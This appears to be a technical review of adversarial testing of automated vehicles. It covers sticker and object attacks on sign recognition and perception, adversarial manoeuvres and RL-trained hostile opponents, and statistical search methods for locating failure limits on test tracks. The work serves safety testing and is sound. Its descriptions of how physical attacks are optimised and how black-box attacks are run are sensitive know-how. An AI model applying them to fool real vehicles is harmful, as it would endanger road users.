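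The search tested version 7.0 of Apollo, the open driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator. It made Apollo break 15 of the 24 traffic laws that the simulator could test. In most cases, the car hesitated or failed to move off, sometimes because Apollo had misclassified a bin as a pedestrian. In one case, an arrangement of bins overloaded the system that reads traffic lights, and Apollo treated a red light as green.

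Some of these violations may have little to do with the objects. The researchers identified 82 specific ways to break the laws, and Apollo broke them in about seven of these ways with no added objects. With seven objects and at most 620 runs, the average rose to 19.75. The effect of the objects is much clearer than any advantage of the new search method. A genetic algorithm averaged 18.25 under the same rules, and the results of individual searches overlapped, so the evidence that the new method is better is weak.

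The researchers also tried objects on Autoware, another open driving system, but they checked only its perception and did not run the full search. Autoware sometimes classified a bin, a mailbox or a pine tree as a pedestrian. They did no physical tests. They also had more access than most outsiders, because they could read the messages Apollo's perception stage sent to the rest of the system. Someone testing a closed product would have to infer the mistake from how the car drove.

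### Making the attack physical

Someone who puts a sticker on a sign controls only part of the scene, whereas a digital attacker controls every pixel. The sticker also looks different to the camera as distance, angle and light change. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, listed other difficulties: the attacker can't control the background, faint changes that work on a screen may be too small for the camera to pick up, and a printer can't reproduce every colour.

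The usual answer is to design the pattern for many views at once. With *m* views, the attacker looks for the pattern *δ* that gives the highest average score,

(1/*m*) × Σ *L*(*t*ⱼ(*x*, *δ*))

where *t*ⱼ(*x*, *δ*) is the altered sign as it appears in view *j*. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs as well as artificial changes in brightness and position. They tested the result with a stationary camera first and then from a moving car. Their stickers made a stop sign look like a different sign in every stationary image and in 84.8% of the video frames. But this was a white-box attack on a classifier they had built themselves, and no vehicle had to brake.

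Without access to the classifier's internals, Feng and colleagues needed about 126,000 queries per attack when the pattern had to work across simulated viewpoints and lighting, over 200 times as many as for the purely digital version. Testing many views also gave them a gradual score, the share of views in which the attack worked, even though the classifier returned only labels. On a track, one drive past a sign also provides many views. If each drive replaced 100 queries, the search would still take 1,260 runs and cost about $341,000, and someone would have to print and mount a new sticker for every pattern.

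An attack's success on digital images is also a poor predictor of its success in print. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a wall and moved a camera towards them. One classifier had labelled the digital version of a sign as a speed limit with over 99% confidence, but the printed version never fooled it. The printed signs made to attack another classifier fooled it every time.

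Adversarial manoeuvres also have to work despite small driving errors. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues searched for manoeuvres that obey traffic law but make another car crash or leave its lane. They found 341 in 7,000 simulated cases against Autoware and the driver-assistance system openpilot. When they replayed examples with errors of up to 5% in steering, throttle and braking, only about a quarter still worked. Most of the examples also failed when the weather changed.

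The car's response is usually less informative than a model's output. An attacker who can see a classifier's confidence in a stop sign fall from 95% to 60% knows that the pattern is working. In the cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested, the dashboard either showed the sign or didn't, and it showed speed limits only after the car had passed them. A tester with instruments can get a finer measure than pass or fail by recording where the car stops, but this can still miss an attack that partly works. If a sticker hides the sign until the car is 30 m away and the car needs only 15 m to brake, the car may stop in the same place as it would without the sticker.

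### Why the track comes last

A simulator can also restore a whole scene to an earlier state. Song and colleagues did this after each trial manoeuvre, then tried another from the same point. On a track, a crew can return the cars to their starting positions, but it can't restore their exact speeds and positions halfway through a manoeuvre, or the contents of the driving system's memory. Song and colleagues describe searching for such attacks on real roads as "unsafe and impractical".

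Testers tend to develop attacks on substitute models or in simulators, discard the ones that fail under simulated changes of view and light, and try a few of the rest on a real vehicle. For the simulated tests, Lan, Choong and colleagues (2024) present a toolkit in *Demo* that puts malicious signs into the CARLA simulator and measures how well an object detector performs.

The physical part of such a study can be small. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran each combination three times, for a total of 105 runs including those with unaltered signs, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. More than 30 attempts per combination might have revealed some variation in the results, but they said they could not do the more than 900 runs this would have required.

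Many attacks are never tested on a real vehicle. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and listed limited real-world testing among the main gaps in the field. They demonstrated their own attack, which combines an infrared laser with false lidar signals, only in simulation.

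## How does step-by-step adjustment find the point of failure?

An attack is simplest to search when it has only one severity setting. The tester uses the result of each run to choose the severity of the next. Explosives engineers and hearing researchers worked out good rules for making this choice long before anyone tested an automated car. With a suitable rule, about ten runs can give a rough estimate of the severity at which the system fails.

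Suppose an automated car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a closed track when a soft dummy car cuts into its lane at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The tester can set the gap between them to anything from 5 to 37 m. The automated car has no room to swerve, so it must slow by 10 m/s before the gap closes. Braking at 8 m/s² takes up 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 m of the gap, and each second of delay before braking takes up another 10 m. A car with a one-second delay therefore needs 16.25 m. At 5 m, even a car with no delay would hit the dummy. Li and colleagues would call that test unfair, but it gives the search a lower limit at which a collision is certain.

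### The failure curve

The severity *x* is 37 m minus the gap, in metres, and runs from 0 to 32. The failure curve *p*(*x*) gives the probability that a run at severity *x* ends in failure. If the car's delay were always one second, the curve would jump from 0 to 1 at a gap of 16.25 m.

The delay of a real car varies. Its perception stage may detect the dummy an image or two later than last time, and the brakes may be warmer. The curve then rises gradually, and near the middle the same gap produces a pass in one run and a collision in the next. A common model for such a curve is the logistic function,

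*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − *m*)/*s*))

where *m* is the midpoint, at which half of the runs fail, and the scale *s* sets how gradual the rise is. Solving for *p* = 0.05 gives *x* = *m* + *s* × ln(0.05/0.95) = *m* − 2.94*s*. The 5% point therefore lies 2.94 scale units below the midpoint. The table assumes a midpoint at a gap of 16.25 m and a scale of 2 m.

| Failure probability | Scale units below the midpoint | Gap |
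|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16.3 m |
| 20.6% | 1.35 | 18.9 m |
| 5% | 2.94 | 22.1 m |
| 1% | 4.60 | 25.4 m |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 30.1 m |

Any of these gaps could be reported as the limit. Two testers could report that the same car fails at 16 m and at 25 m, and both could be right. An operational limit therefore means little unless the probability of failure at that limit is also reported.

### Stepping and halving

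To make the search rules easier to follow, we assume for now that the car behaves consistently, passing at every gap above 16.25 m and failing at every gap below. We also assume the tester already knows that it passes at 37 m.

The tester starts with a 36 m gap and increases the severity by shortening it one metre after each pass. The search ends at the first failure and takes at most 32 runs. In this example it takes 21, with a single collision at 16 m, where the car hits the dummy at a relative speed of only 7 km/h. This method is the gentlest on the vehicle, but most of its runs are at gaps the car handles easily.

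Stepping down starts at the most severe setting, 5 m, and widens the gap until the car passes the test. It also takes at most 32 runs. In this example it takes 13. Twelve of them end in a collision, six at the full 36 km/h because the gap closes before the brakes act. Stepping down makes more sense when failures do little harm, or when the system may be robust, because one pass at the highest severity can then end the search. Lambertenghi and colleagues stepped down from the highest severity in their Passat tests.

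Bisection tests the middle of the range and discards half of it each time. The limit lies in one of the 32 one-metre intervals between a known pass at 37 m and a certain failure at 5 m, and five runs reduce these to one. The car passes at 21 m, fails at 13, passes at 17, and fails at 15 and 16, so the limit is between 16 and 17 m. If the tester were not sure that the car fails at 5 m, checking would take a sixth run. Locating the limit to within ten centimetres would take nine runs with bisection and up to 320 with fixed steps.

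The next table allows ten minutes for a pass and 20 for a collision, the slower reset described earlier.

| Method | Most runs it could need | Runs here | Collisions here | Fastest impact | Track time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping up | 32 | 21 | 1 | 7 km/h | 3 h 40 min |
| Stepping down | 32 | 13 | 12 | 36 km/h | 4 h 10 min |
| Bisection | 5 | 5 | 3 | 26 km/h | 1 h 20 min |

Bisection takes 2 hours 20 minutes less than stepping up, which saves about $3,800 at Mcity's non-member rates, but it causes two more collisions. Stepping up is cheaper if each collision does more than about $1,900 of damage. A soft dummy should keep the damage below that in most runs.

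### Adding chance

Bisection becomes unreliable when the same gap can produce different results. On the gradual curve, the car fails at 21 m in about one run in 12. If that happens on the first run, bisection discards every gap below 21 m. The car will probably pass the remaining four runs, and the tester will report a limit between 21 and 22 m, about 5 m from the curve's midpoint. Running each gap three times and taking the majority result cuts the risk of this first error to about 2%, but the search takes up to 15 runs.

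Stepping up tends to stop the search early, because the car has some chance of failing at each gap on the way. The measured limit therefore depends on the step size as well as on the car. The median search ends at 18 m with one-metre steps but at 19.5 m with half-metre steps, which give the same car more chances to fail.

Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, raised the same objection to a standard hearing test, in which the examiner lowers the volume until the listener stops responding. The result depends on the starting volume and the step size, and most of the trials are far from the level the examiner wants to measure.

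Testing a fixed set of gaps several times each would avoid these biases but waste effort. According to MIT OpenCourseWare notes for a hearing laboratory, trials with clearly audible or clearly inaudible sounds do little to improve the estimate. The same is true of cut-ins at 35 m and at 6 m.

### The up-and-down method

A better approach is to keep testing after the first failure and stay close to the limit. In the up-and-down method, the tester makes the next run one step harder after every pass and one step easier after every failure. *upndown Package Vignette 1*, a guide to statistical software, traces the method to the Second World War, when engineers wanted to find the height at which half of the explosives they dropped would go off. Georg von Békésy independently developed a nearly identical procedure for testing hearing. W. J. Dixon and A. M. Mood published a way to analyse the results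 in 1948, and engineers have since used the method to find the load that breaks steel gears.

Here is a possible search for the cut-in limit, starting at 20 m with steps of 2 m.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 20 | 18 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Result | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass |

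The search reverses direction whenever the result changes from pass to fail or back. Levitt recommends continuing for at least six or eight reversals. This search has six, at 16, 18, 14, 18, 16 and 18 m, which average 16.7 m. The true midpoint is 16.25 m, so the estimate is within half a metre after ten runs and four collisions. The runs would take 2 hours 20 minutes on the track. Another search on the same car could easily miss the midpoint by more.

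The method estimates the 50% point, the gap at which the car fails half the time, because the search keeps returning to it. At wider gaps the car mostly passes, so the search moves towards shorter ones, where the car mostly fails and the search moves back. An unlucky result does less harm than in bisection because later runs can correct it.

In animal experiments with all-or-nothing responses, up-and-down trials can reach the same precision as trials at fixed levels with as few as one-fifth of the subjects, according to *Staircase bioassay* (1991). *The up-and-down method for small samples* (Dixon, 1965) adapted the method to very short series and published tables of estimates for nominal sample sizes up to six. The error in these estimates depended little on the starting level or the spacing of the steps, which would suit a tester who can make only a few runs.

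With Levitt's simpler analysis, the tester has to choose the step more carefully. Levitt advises erring on the large side. A first step twice the ideal size reduces efficiency by 25%, while one half the ideal size eliminates nearly all of it, because the search takes so long to reach the limit. The tester can also shrink the steps as the search proceeds, by setting the step after run *n* to *c*/*n*. The best value of *c* is 0.5 divided by the slope of the curve at the midpoint. In the cut-in example the slope is 0.125 per metre, so *c* is 4 m and the first four steps are 4, 2, 1.3 and 1 m. The tester doesn't know the slope in advance, but Levitt reports that halving the step once, after the search has changed direction a few times, works almost as well if the first guesses are reasonable.

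Statisticians disagree about how to estimate the point of failure from the results. Levitt favours averaging the reversals, and cites simulations in which this was more efficient than a standard statistical fit in experiments of fewer than 30 trials. Kershaw (1985), in *Asymptotic Properties of w̄, an Estimator of the ED50*, compared averaging with Dixon and Mood's calculation on logistic curves and preferred their calculation. Oron, in *dixonmood*, the documentation for a software version of that calculation, now recommends a newer method over both. A tester can apply all three to the same results without more track runs. Levitt considers the choice of test levels more important, since even a sophisticated analysis cannot make up for badly chosen ones.

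### Three passes in a row

A car that hits the dummy half the time is far beyond any acceptable limit. Levitt's transformed method targets a severity with a lower failure rate by requiring more passes before each increase. In one version, the tester raises the severity only after three passes in a row at the same level, and lowers it after any failure.

If the failure probability at a given gap is *p*, the car passes three times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)³. The search is equally likely to move in either direction when

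(1 − *p*)³ = 0.5, so *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/3) = 0.206

The adjustment therefore settles near a 20.6% failure rate, which occurs at 18.9 m in the example. Requiring two passes instead of three gives 29.3%, and requiring four gives 15.9%.

Each move now takes an average of 2.4 runs, so ten moves take about 24 runs instead of ten. The number of collisions stays at about five, because half of the moves follow a failure under either rule. The extra runs are mostly passes. The whole search would take about 4 hours 50 minutes and cost $7,900. For attacks that might damage the car, 24 runs with five failures seem a better use of the track than 24 up-and-down runs with 12 failures.

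This approach takes many runs when the target failure rate is low. To settle near 5%, the tester would need 14 passes in a row before each step, and ten moves would take about 100 runs.

### Reaching the 5% point

Testers can estimate the 5% point with fewer runs by measuring two easier points and extending the curve. If the up-and-down method gives a midpoint of 16.25 m and the three-pass rule gives 18.95 m, the two points are 2.70 m apart. On a logistic curve that distance is 1.35 scale units, so one unit is 2 m. The 5% point is 2.94 units, or 5.9 m, beyond the midpoint, at 22.1 m.

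Small errors grow in this calculation. If the three-pass search comes out 1 m too wide, the estimated 5% point moves by 2.2 m, to 24.3 m. The assumed shape of the curve also matters, especially far from the midpoint. A normal-distribution curve through the same two points puts the 5% point at 21.7 m, close to the logistic estimate. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, it gives 26.4 m, while the logistic curve gives 30.1 m. A few dozen runs near the midpoint aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

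Estimating the spread also takes more runs than finding one point. Levitt estimated it in a hearing experiment by running two searches at once, one on each side of the midpoint. Each test took an average of 60 trials when the searches settled at 29.3% and 70.7%, and 76 when they settled further out, at 15.9% and 84.1%. The wider pair was more precise, even allowing for its extra trials. About half of the runs would end in failure with either pair, so 60 to 76 runs on a track would take 15 to 19 hours and cost roughly $24,000 to $31,000.

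The tester can instead pick one gap and show directly that the failure rate there is below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the car would pass *n* independent runs in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59 (4.8%). So 59 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. These runs take nearly ten hours and cost about $16,000. If the tester planned from the start to allow one failure, the test would need 93 runs. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, or about $81,000.

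This test requires no assumption about the curve's shape, but even a safe car can fail it. At 25.4 m, where the true failure rate is 1%, the car has only a 55% chance of passing all 59 runs. At 30.1 m, where the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 94%. The tester therefore needs to choose a gap well on the safe side of the estimated 5% point, so the result will understate what the car can do.

### Speed steps in emergency-braking tests

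Safety testers already use stepped searches on production cars. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, sets out tests of automatic emergency braking, a form of driver assistance, in its *AEB C2C Test Protocol* (2023). In one test, the car drives towards a stationary soft dummy car, and the approach speed sets the severity. If the maker has supplied no performance predictions, the laboratory raises the speed by 10 km/h after each run in which the car avoids contact completely. After the first contact, the laboratory lowers the speed by 5 km/h, then raises it in steps of 5 km/h.

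Suppose a car avoids the target at 10, 20, 30 and 40 km/h but hits it at 50. The laboratory then tries 45 km/h. If the car avoids the target, the limit lies between 45 and 50 km/h. Finding this takes six runs, compared with nine if the speed had risen in steps of 5 km/h from the start. The laboratory keeps testing at higher speeds to measure how much the car slows before impact. It stops when the car slows by less than 5 km/h or hits the target at a relative speed above 50 km/h. Starting with slow runs and stopping at these thresholds limits the damage.

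ISO (2022), the international standard for such tests, has similar measures, including the highest speed at which the car avoids a collision and the impact speed when a collision first occurs. Neither measures the probability of failure. Under Euro NCAP's stepping rule, one pass at 45 km/h and one contact at 50 km/h would also leave the failure rate at both speeds almost unknown.

The current protocol, Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), relies mainly on checking the carmaker's predictions. For each scenario, Euro NCAP picks three to five test points at random from the standard range and two from an extended range. If the carmaker supplies no predictions, Euro NCAP's secretariat decides how to test. Random checks take fewer runs than a search, and they prevent the carmaker from preparing only for a few known points. But they require a predicted result to check against,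 which an outsider attacking a car with stickers won't have.

The 2026 protocol allows for chance by giving impact speeds a tolerance of 2 km/h and letting the maker pay for two more runs if a car misses its prediction. The car must pass both. The retest protects makers from an unlucky run, but it also lets through cars that perform inconsistently. A car that misses its prediction in half of all runs would still pass 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5² = 62.5% of the time, and one that misses in a fifth of runs would pass 93% of the time.

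Euro NCAP leaves some of the most dangerous cases, including all head-on collisions, out of its regular track tests. These tests could damage the car or injure someone, or the target platforms can't perform them. For these cases, the carmaker supplies simulation results or its own track data. An adversarial tester faces the same problem at the severe end of the test range but doesn't have the carmaker's data.

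Other tests check a car against a fixed requirement instead of looking for its limit. The American emergency-braking rule adopted in 2024 requires new cars to avoid a collision with a lead vehicle completely under set conditions, with compliance due by September 2029, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins. This kind of test shows whether a car meets the requirement, but not how much margin it has.

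### When a harder test is easier to pass

All of these searches assume that the failure probability never falls as severity rises, a property called monotonicity. Levitt says this is the only assumption the up-and-down method requires, and that most hearing experiments satisfy it. Driving systems may violate it more often, because different parts of the software can take over at different distances.

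A car might have an emergency brake that reacts very quickly to anything that cuts in at 13 m or less, and an ordinary planner that handles wider gaps but reacts too slowly between 14 and 18 m. The car would pass at 19 m and above, fail from 14 to 18 m, pass again from 9 to 13 m, and fail below 9 m. A tester using bisection would try 21, 13 and 9 m, which all pass, then 7 and 8 m, which both fail. The tester would report a limit between 8 and 9 m and miss the failures from 14 to 18 m.

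The tester can avoid this by sampling the whole range before searching. Eight runs spaced 4 m apart, at 33, 29, 25 and so on down to 5 m, would include one at 17 m and find the band. The spacing has to be smaller than the narrowest band that matters, whose width the tester can only guess. If chance also affects the outcome, a single run at 17 m might pass by luck, so surprising results are worth repeating. The tester can also start one search from the easy end and another from the severe end. If they settle in different places, the curve probably has more than one crossing.

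Levitt's formula for shrinking steps assumes that the curve is roughly straight near the target, and he warns of difficulties if it jumps there. Software with a fixed threshold could easily produce such a jump. Bisection handles a clean jump well, so a tester can use it with more confidence if repeated runs at each of several gaps give identical results.

### Rain, warm brakes and new software

The limit can move during the search. If rain reduces the available braking from 8 to 5 m/s², the car in the example needs 10 m to brake instead of 6.25 m, and its limit moves from 16.25 to 20 m. Bisection can't follow this change, because it has already discarded the gaps where the new limit might be. The up-and-down method follows a gradual drift, and the tester can see from its reversals that the limit is moving. Levitt notes that nobody had yet established how precisely the method follows the drift.

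It is better to prevent drift where possible. Euro NCAP's 2023 protocol requires a dry surface, temperatures between 5 and 40°C, wind below 10 m/s and visibility above 1 km, and the laboratory must record the temperature, wind and light at least every 30 minutes. New tyres need a set series of circles and weaving manoeuvres before testing starts. Tests must be at least 90 seconds apart. If the break exceeds ten minutes, the driver makes three brake stops from 72 km/h before the next run. If a crew needs 20 minutes to reset a soft car after a collision, the driver would have to make these stops each time.

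A tester can also repeat one easy gap and one difficult gap about every ten runs to check whether the results have changed. When comparing two attacks, such as two stickers, the tester should run both searches together, choosing at random which one gets the next run. Any drift then affects both, so the comparison remains fair even if the individual limits shift.

One run can also affect the next, for instance if the brakes are still hot or the system still has a sign in memory. Levitt checks for this by running two identical searches side by side, one using only trials that follow a pass and the other only trials that follow a failure. If the searches settle at clearly different levels, the trials aren't independent. This check doubles the number of runs. On a track it may be cheaper to restart the driving system and cool the brakes after every run, whether it was a pass or a failure.

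A software update between runs changes the system under test, so results from before and after it belong to different failure curves. Testers should turn off automatic updates or disconnect the car from the maker's network, provided the system still works normally, and record the software version before every run. If an update is installed anyway, it is safest to restart the search, because repeating a few earlier gaps would reveal only a large change. For example, an update that moved the limit from 16.25 to 18.25 m would raise the failure rate at 18 m from 29% to 53%, and two or three runs can't detect that difference.

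### The driver who brakes too soon

If a safety driver takes over early, testers can't tell whether the car would have avoided a collision. The car in the example starts braking one second after the dummy cuts in. A nervous driver who brakes after 0.7 seconds would interrupt every run, even at a gap of 37 m, where the car would have stopped closing on the dummy with room to spare. The car would then appear to fail at every gap if these runs were counted as failures, or at none if they were counted as passes.

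The tester can decide in advance when to intervene. With the car still closing at 10 m/s, the last point at which full braking can avoid a collision is 6.25 m from the dummy. If the system has done nothing by then, it has failed, whatever the driver does next. A person can't act that precisely, since the car travels 5 m during half a second's hesitation, but a braking robot can come close. Euro NCAP's 2023 protocol lets the laboratory use a robot this way at junctions, once the car reaches the last position at which its own system could have avoided the collision or greatly reduced its severity.

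If the target is a soft dummy and the impact speed is low, the driver can let the car hit it. Where a collision is too dangerous, as with an attack on steering near a barrier, the driver will sometimes have to take over early. The tester can repeat those runs, or mark them as undecided and calculate the limit twice, first counting them all as failures and then as passes. If the two limits are far apart, the result depends as much on the driver's caution as on the car's ability.

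## How are limits mapped when several conditions vary or other traffic reacts?

In clear air, the car in the cut-in example avoids a collision if the gap is at least 16.25 m. If thick fog delays its braking from 1 second after the cut-in to 1.8 seconds, it needs 24.25 m. The car can therefore handle a 20 m gap in clear air and a 30 m gap in this fog, but it crashes with a 20 m gap in the fog. A tester who measured the gap limit in clear air and tried the fog only with a 30 m gap would miss this failure.

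The gap the car needs is

*g* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the closing speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the braking rate, here 8 m/s².

| Closing speed | Gap needed in clear air | Gap needed in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 6.6 m | 10.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 16.3 m | 24.3 m |
| 15 m/s | 29.1 m | 41.1 m |

When gap and closing speed both vary, the limit is a curve with passes on one side and failures on the other. When fog density varies as well, the limit is a surface. The fog adds 4 m to the minimum passing gap at the lowest closing speed and 12 m at the highest, so the tester can't measure its effect at one speed and apply it to the others.

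### Following the boundary

A full grid tests every combination of conditions. With 32 gaps and 20 closing speeds (5 to 14.5 m/s in steps of 0.5), it takes 640 runs. The grid would occupy the track for 13 days and cost $173,000 at Mcity's non-member rates. Most of the runs would be far from the limit.

If the car behaves consistently, bisection finds the limit at each closing speed in five runs, or 100 runs for all 20 speeds. The tester needs fewer runs if each limit is used to predict the next. In this example the limit changes by less than 2 m from one closing speed to the next, so two runs per speed are enough after the first bisection. The whole curve then takes 5 + 19 × 2 = 43 runs.

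| Method | Gap and closing speed | With ten fog levels as well |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 640 runs | 6,400 runs |
| Bisection at each setting | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
| Following the boundary | 43 runs | About 430 runs |

Following the boundary still takes many more runs as conditions are added. With *n* settings for each of *d* conditions, a grid needs *n*^*d* runs and a boundary search needs a small multiple of *n*^(*d*−1). For five conditions with ten settings each, the boundary search would take more than 10,000 runs. As when only one condition varies, the tester should sample the whole range first, in case there is a separate region of failures.

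### Letting a model choose the next run

The statistical model that Bayesian optimisation fits to earlier results is called a surrogate. It can help find the boundary as well as the most dangerous cases. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, used adaptive sampling to look for places where a small change in the test causes a large change in the outcome. A common surrogate for this purpose is the Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. It usually measures similarity with a formula such as

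*k* = e^(−*D*²/(2ℓ²))

where *D* is the distance between two settings and ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. If ℓ is 3 m, a run at a 20 m gap tells the model a lot about a 21 m gap (*k* = 0.95) and little about a 26 m gap (*k* = 0.14). The model's predicted score for a setting is *μ*, and its uncertainty *σ* is small near completed runs and large elsewhere.

The score here could be the smallest gap between the vehicles, with zero as the limit. After a collision, the tester can use the extra gap the car would have needed, as a negative number. For example, a car that was braking at 8 m/s² when it hit the dummy at 7 km/h needed about 0.25 m more, so its score would be about −0.25 m.

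One selection rule, called Straddle, picks the setting with the highest value of 1.96*σ* − |*μ*|. This favours settings whose predicted range extends well to both sides of the limit.

| Candidate | Predicted distance left | Uncertainty | Straddle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 m | 2 m | −2.1 |
| B | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 |
| C | 3 m | 3 m | 2.9 |

The tester runs C next because its predicted result is more uncertain than B's, even though B is closer to the predicted limit. A will almost certainly pass, so the tester can leave it out. *SimFusion* (2026) describes a similar way to avoid unnecessary runs in simulation, where a computationally demanding simulator runs only if the surrogate's predicted range includes both a pass and a failure.

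*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) presents GUARD, a system developed for simulation that also chooses runs that are near the boundary or hard to predict. GUARD estimates the probability of passing across the whole range of conditions, then uses a threshold to divide that range into pass, fail and unknown. Setting the threshold at a 5% failure rate would map the operational limit as defined earlier.

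### How many runs published searches used

Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, mapped when a simulated car would hit the back of a traffic jam on a bend. They varied the car's speed, the speed of the last vehicle in the jam and the width of the car's radar beam. They used 90 of 100 simulations to fit a Gaussian process and the other ten to check it. The model predicted nine or all ten of the checks correctly, depending on how they had spread the runs.

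Ten checks are too few to say much about accuracy. The boundaries from two sets of 100 runs lay up to 4.5 units apart, on a scale that mixes km/h and degrees. With 1,000 runs per set, the difference fell to 1.25. Batsch and colleagues chose all their settings in advance, so a search that concentrated on the boundary might have needed fewer runs. An outside tester also couldn't vary the radar beam, which is part of the car.

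*Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) describes an adaptive search for cases with a time to collision below one second in a simulated cut-in with three adjustable values. The search started with 64 runs and added six batches of ten, each chosen with a Gaussian process, for a total of 124. The same number of runs at the Mcity test track would take nearly 21 hours and cost about $33,600.

*Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018) used only 20 test points in a two-parameter traffic simulation. But its simulator returned a probability of hard braking at each point, while a track run gives only a single pass or fail result.

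*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) used simulation to search for pairs of nearly identical situations in which the car passed one and failed the other. Each search was limited to 400 simulations, not counting repeats. To allow for chance, the study repeated each pair three times, kept those that showed this difference at least twice, and repeated the remaining pairs ten more times at the end.

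### Covering the range instead

An auditor who only wants to know whether a car is competent may not need the exact boundary. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) spreads tests over the whole range of gaps and closing speeds, with more where the driving is harder. It grades each case by comparing the braking required with how human drivers braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. It skips trivial cases and those beyond observed human ability.

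In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same team tested Autoware in simulation. Autoware avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in cases, each run three times. It passed six of the 14 driving skills tested. Running the full set of 783 cases (2,349 runs) on Mcity's track would take 49 days and cost about $637,000.

The team chose enough cases for a stated confidence of 95%, but that figure holds only if a pass also covers similar cases. That assumption would be false if a narrow band of failures lay between two passes, as in the emergency-braking example. A case with a failure rate of around 20%, the level that Levitt's three-pass rule converges on, could also pass all three of its runs.

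Liu and colleagues kept the other vehicle at a constant speed to make the cut-in easy to stage on a track, so the vehicle did not react to the tested car as a hostile driver would.

### An opponent with adjustable hostility

In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a software-controlled vehicle to obstruct the car under test. At each moment, the opponent observes the nearby vehicles' positions, speeds and directions, then chooses to slow down, keep its speed or speed up. The method, ExamPPO, needs no access to the tested car's software.

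The opponent's reward has four parts:

reward = sin(*α*) × obstruction + cos(*α*) × progress + off-road penalty + collision term

The last two parts, obstruction and progress, also have fixed weights. The obstruction part is a weighted sum of four items. The first rewards the opponent for staying fairly close to the tested car without getting dangerously near. The second gives 1 point if the tested car slows below 0.5 m/s, and half a point if it slows below 3.5 m/s. The third gives the opponent 1 point for braking harder than 1.5 m/s² within 6 m of the car, and the fourth gives it 0.8 points for being in front of the car within 15 m. The progress part rewards the opponent for moving along and penalises it for dropping below 1 m/s.

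The angle *α*, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees, sets the intensity. Guo and colleagues used five levels: 9, 27, 45, 63 and 81 degrees. At level 1, obstruction has a weight of 0.16 and progress 0.99, so the opponent mostly just drives. At level 5, these weights are reversed. The collision term switches from −1 at levels 1 and 2 to +1 at levels 3 to 5, where the opponent is rewarded for crashing.

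During training, the researchers picked a level at random for each drive and gave it to the opponent as an input, so one trained opponent could play all five levels. Training took 200,000 time steps for each traffic scene. To test a car, they start at level 1 and raise the level until the car fails.

They tested three driving programs at a junction without traffic lights: a rule-based one, a learned one, and a learned one with memory of earlier moments. They also tested the rule-based program on a highway and at a merge. The table gives the share of drives that ended in a collision.

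| Scene and program | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, rule-based | 2% | 0% | 28% | 96% | 98% |
| Junction, learned | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% | 96% |
| Junction, learned with memory | 30% | 24% | 32% | 98% | 98% |
| Highway, rule-based | 0% | 0% | 20% | 12% | 80% |
| Merge, rule-based | 0% | 0% | 8% | 18% | 16% |

The setting clearly changes how dangerous the opponent is, but it works less well as a measuring scale. On the highway, collisions fell between levels 3 and 4, which violates the monotonicity that stepped searches need. At the junction, the collision rate jumped from around 30% at level 3 to nearly 100% at level 4, with no level in between to locate the limit.

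Guo and colleagues conclude that the program with memory was the most robust, but the table doesn't support this. That program crashed in 30% of drives at level 1, where the opponent barely tried to obstruct it. The learned program without memory had no collisions at level 1 but completed only 62% of its drives. A separate comparison of opponents apparently used the same learned program, junction and intensity as the 44% result, but the collision rate was 96%. Guo and colleagues don't explain the difference.

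All of this evidence comes from highway-env, a lightweight simulator. On a track, the opponent could be a robotic platform, which would have to follow the tested car's position and speed continuously. It could also be virtual, as on platforms such as VP-AutoTest that put a real car among simulated traffic. Two laboratories would also need the same trained opponent to compare results, because "level 3", unlike a 20 m gap, has no physical meaning.

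### Which collisions count

A sufficiently hostile opponent can make any vehicle crash, so a test that uses one is unfair in the sense Li and colleagues describe. The usual solution is to count only collisions that a competent driver would have avoided. An annex to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, the UN rule for automated lane keeping, gives guidance on critical traffic scenarios and includes a mathematical model of a "competent and careful" driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes the model in detail.

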